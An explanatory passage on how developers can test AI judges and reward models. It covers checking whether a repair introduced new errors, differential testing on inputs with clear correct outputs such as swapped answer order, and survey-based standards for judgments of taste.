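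Developers should test a repaired model on more than the bias they were trying to fix. He and colleagues retrained three reward models and used a separate benchmark to measure their general ability. Overall accuracy can still hide new errors. If a repair corrects 60 of 1,000 rankings and spoils 55 others, accuracy rises by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. With an AI judge, some of these changes would be noise, so the developer should also count how many verdicts change when the old judge runs twice on the same cases.

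### Testing only where the answer is clear

Differential testing needs agreement about the right output only for the inputs in the test, so it can suit judges even if nobody can write a standard for good answers. Csmith found hundreds of compiler bugs although it generated only programs whose meaning was clear.

A tester of judges can be just as selective. Suitable inputs include answers with a planted factual error, prompts with an explicit word limit, and the same two answers in reverse order. People who disagree about which of two poems is better can still agree that a judge's verdict should not depend on the order in which the poems appear. Contested pairs are also a minority in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, although some of the remaining pairs are ties or close calls.

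These tests don't directly cover the most important cases, because developers use judges mainly for work that no program can mark. But they can find faults that also affect that work. A reward model that favours invented quotations in answers to factual questions may also favour them in essays and advice. The tester has to check this for each kind of task, because biases can vary by topic, as the bias towards triple spacing did.

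For questions of pure taste, a developer can create a standard by deciding whose preferences count. If the judge is supposed to predict which of two poems most of a magazine's subscribers would choose, a survey of subscribers can show whether the judge is right.
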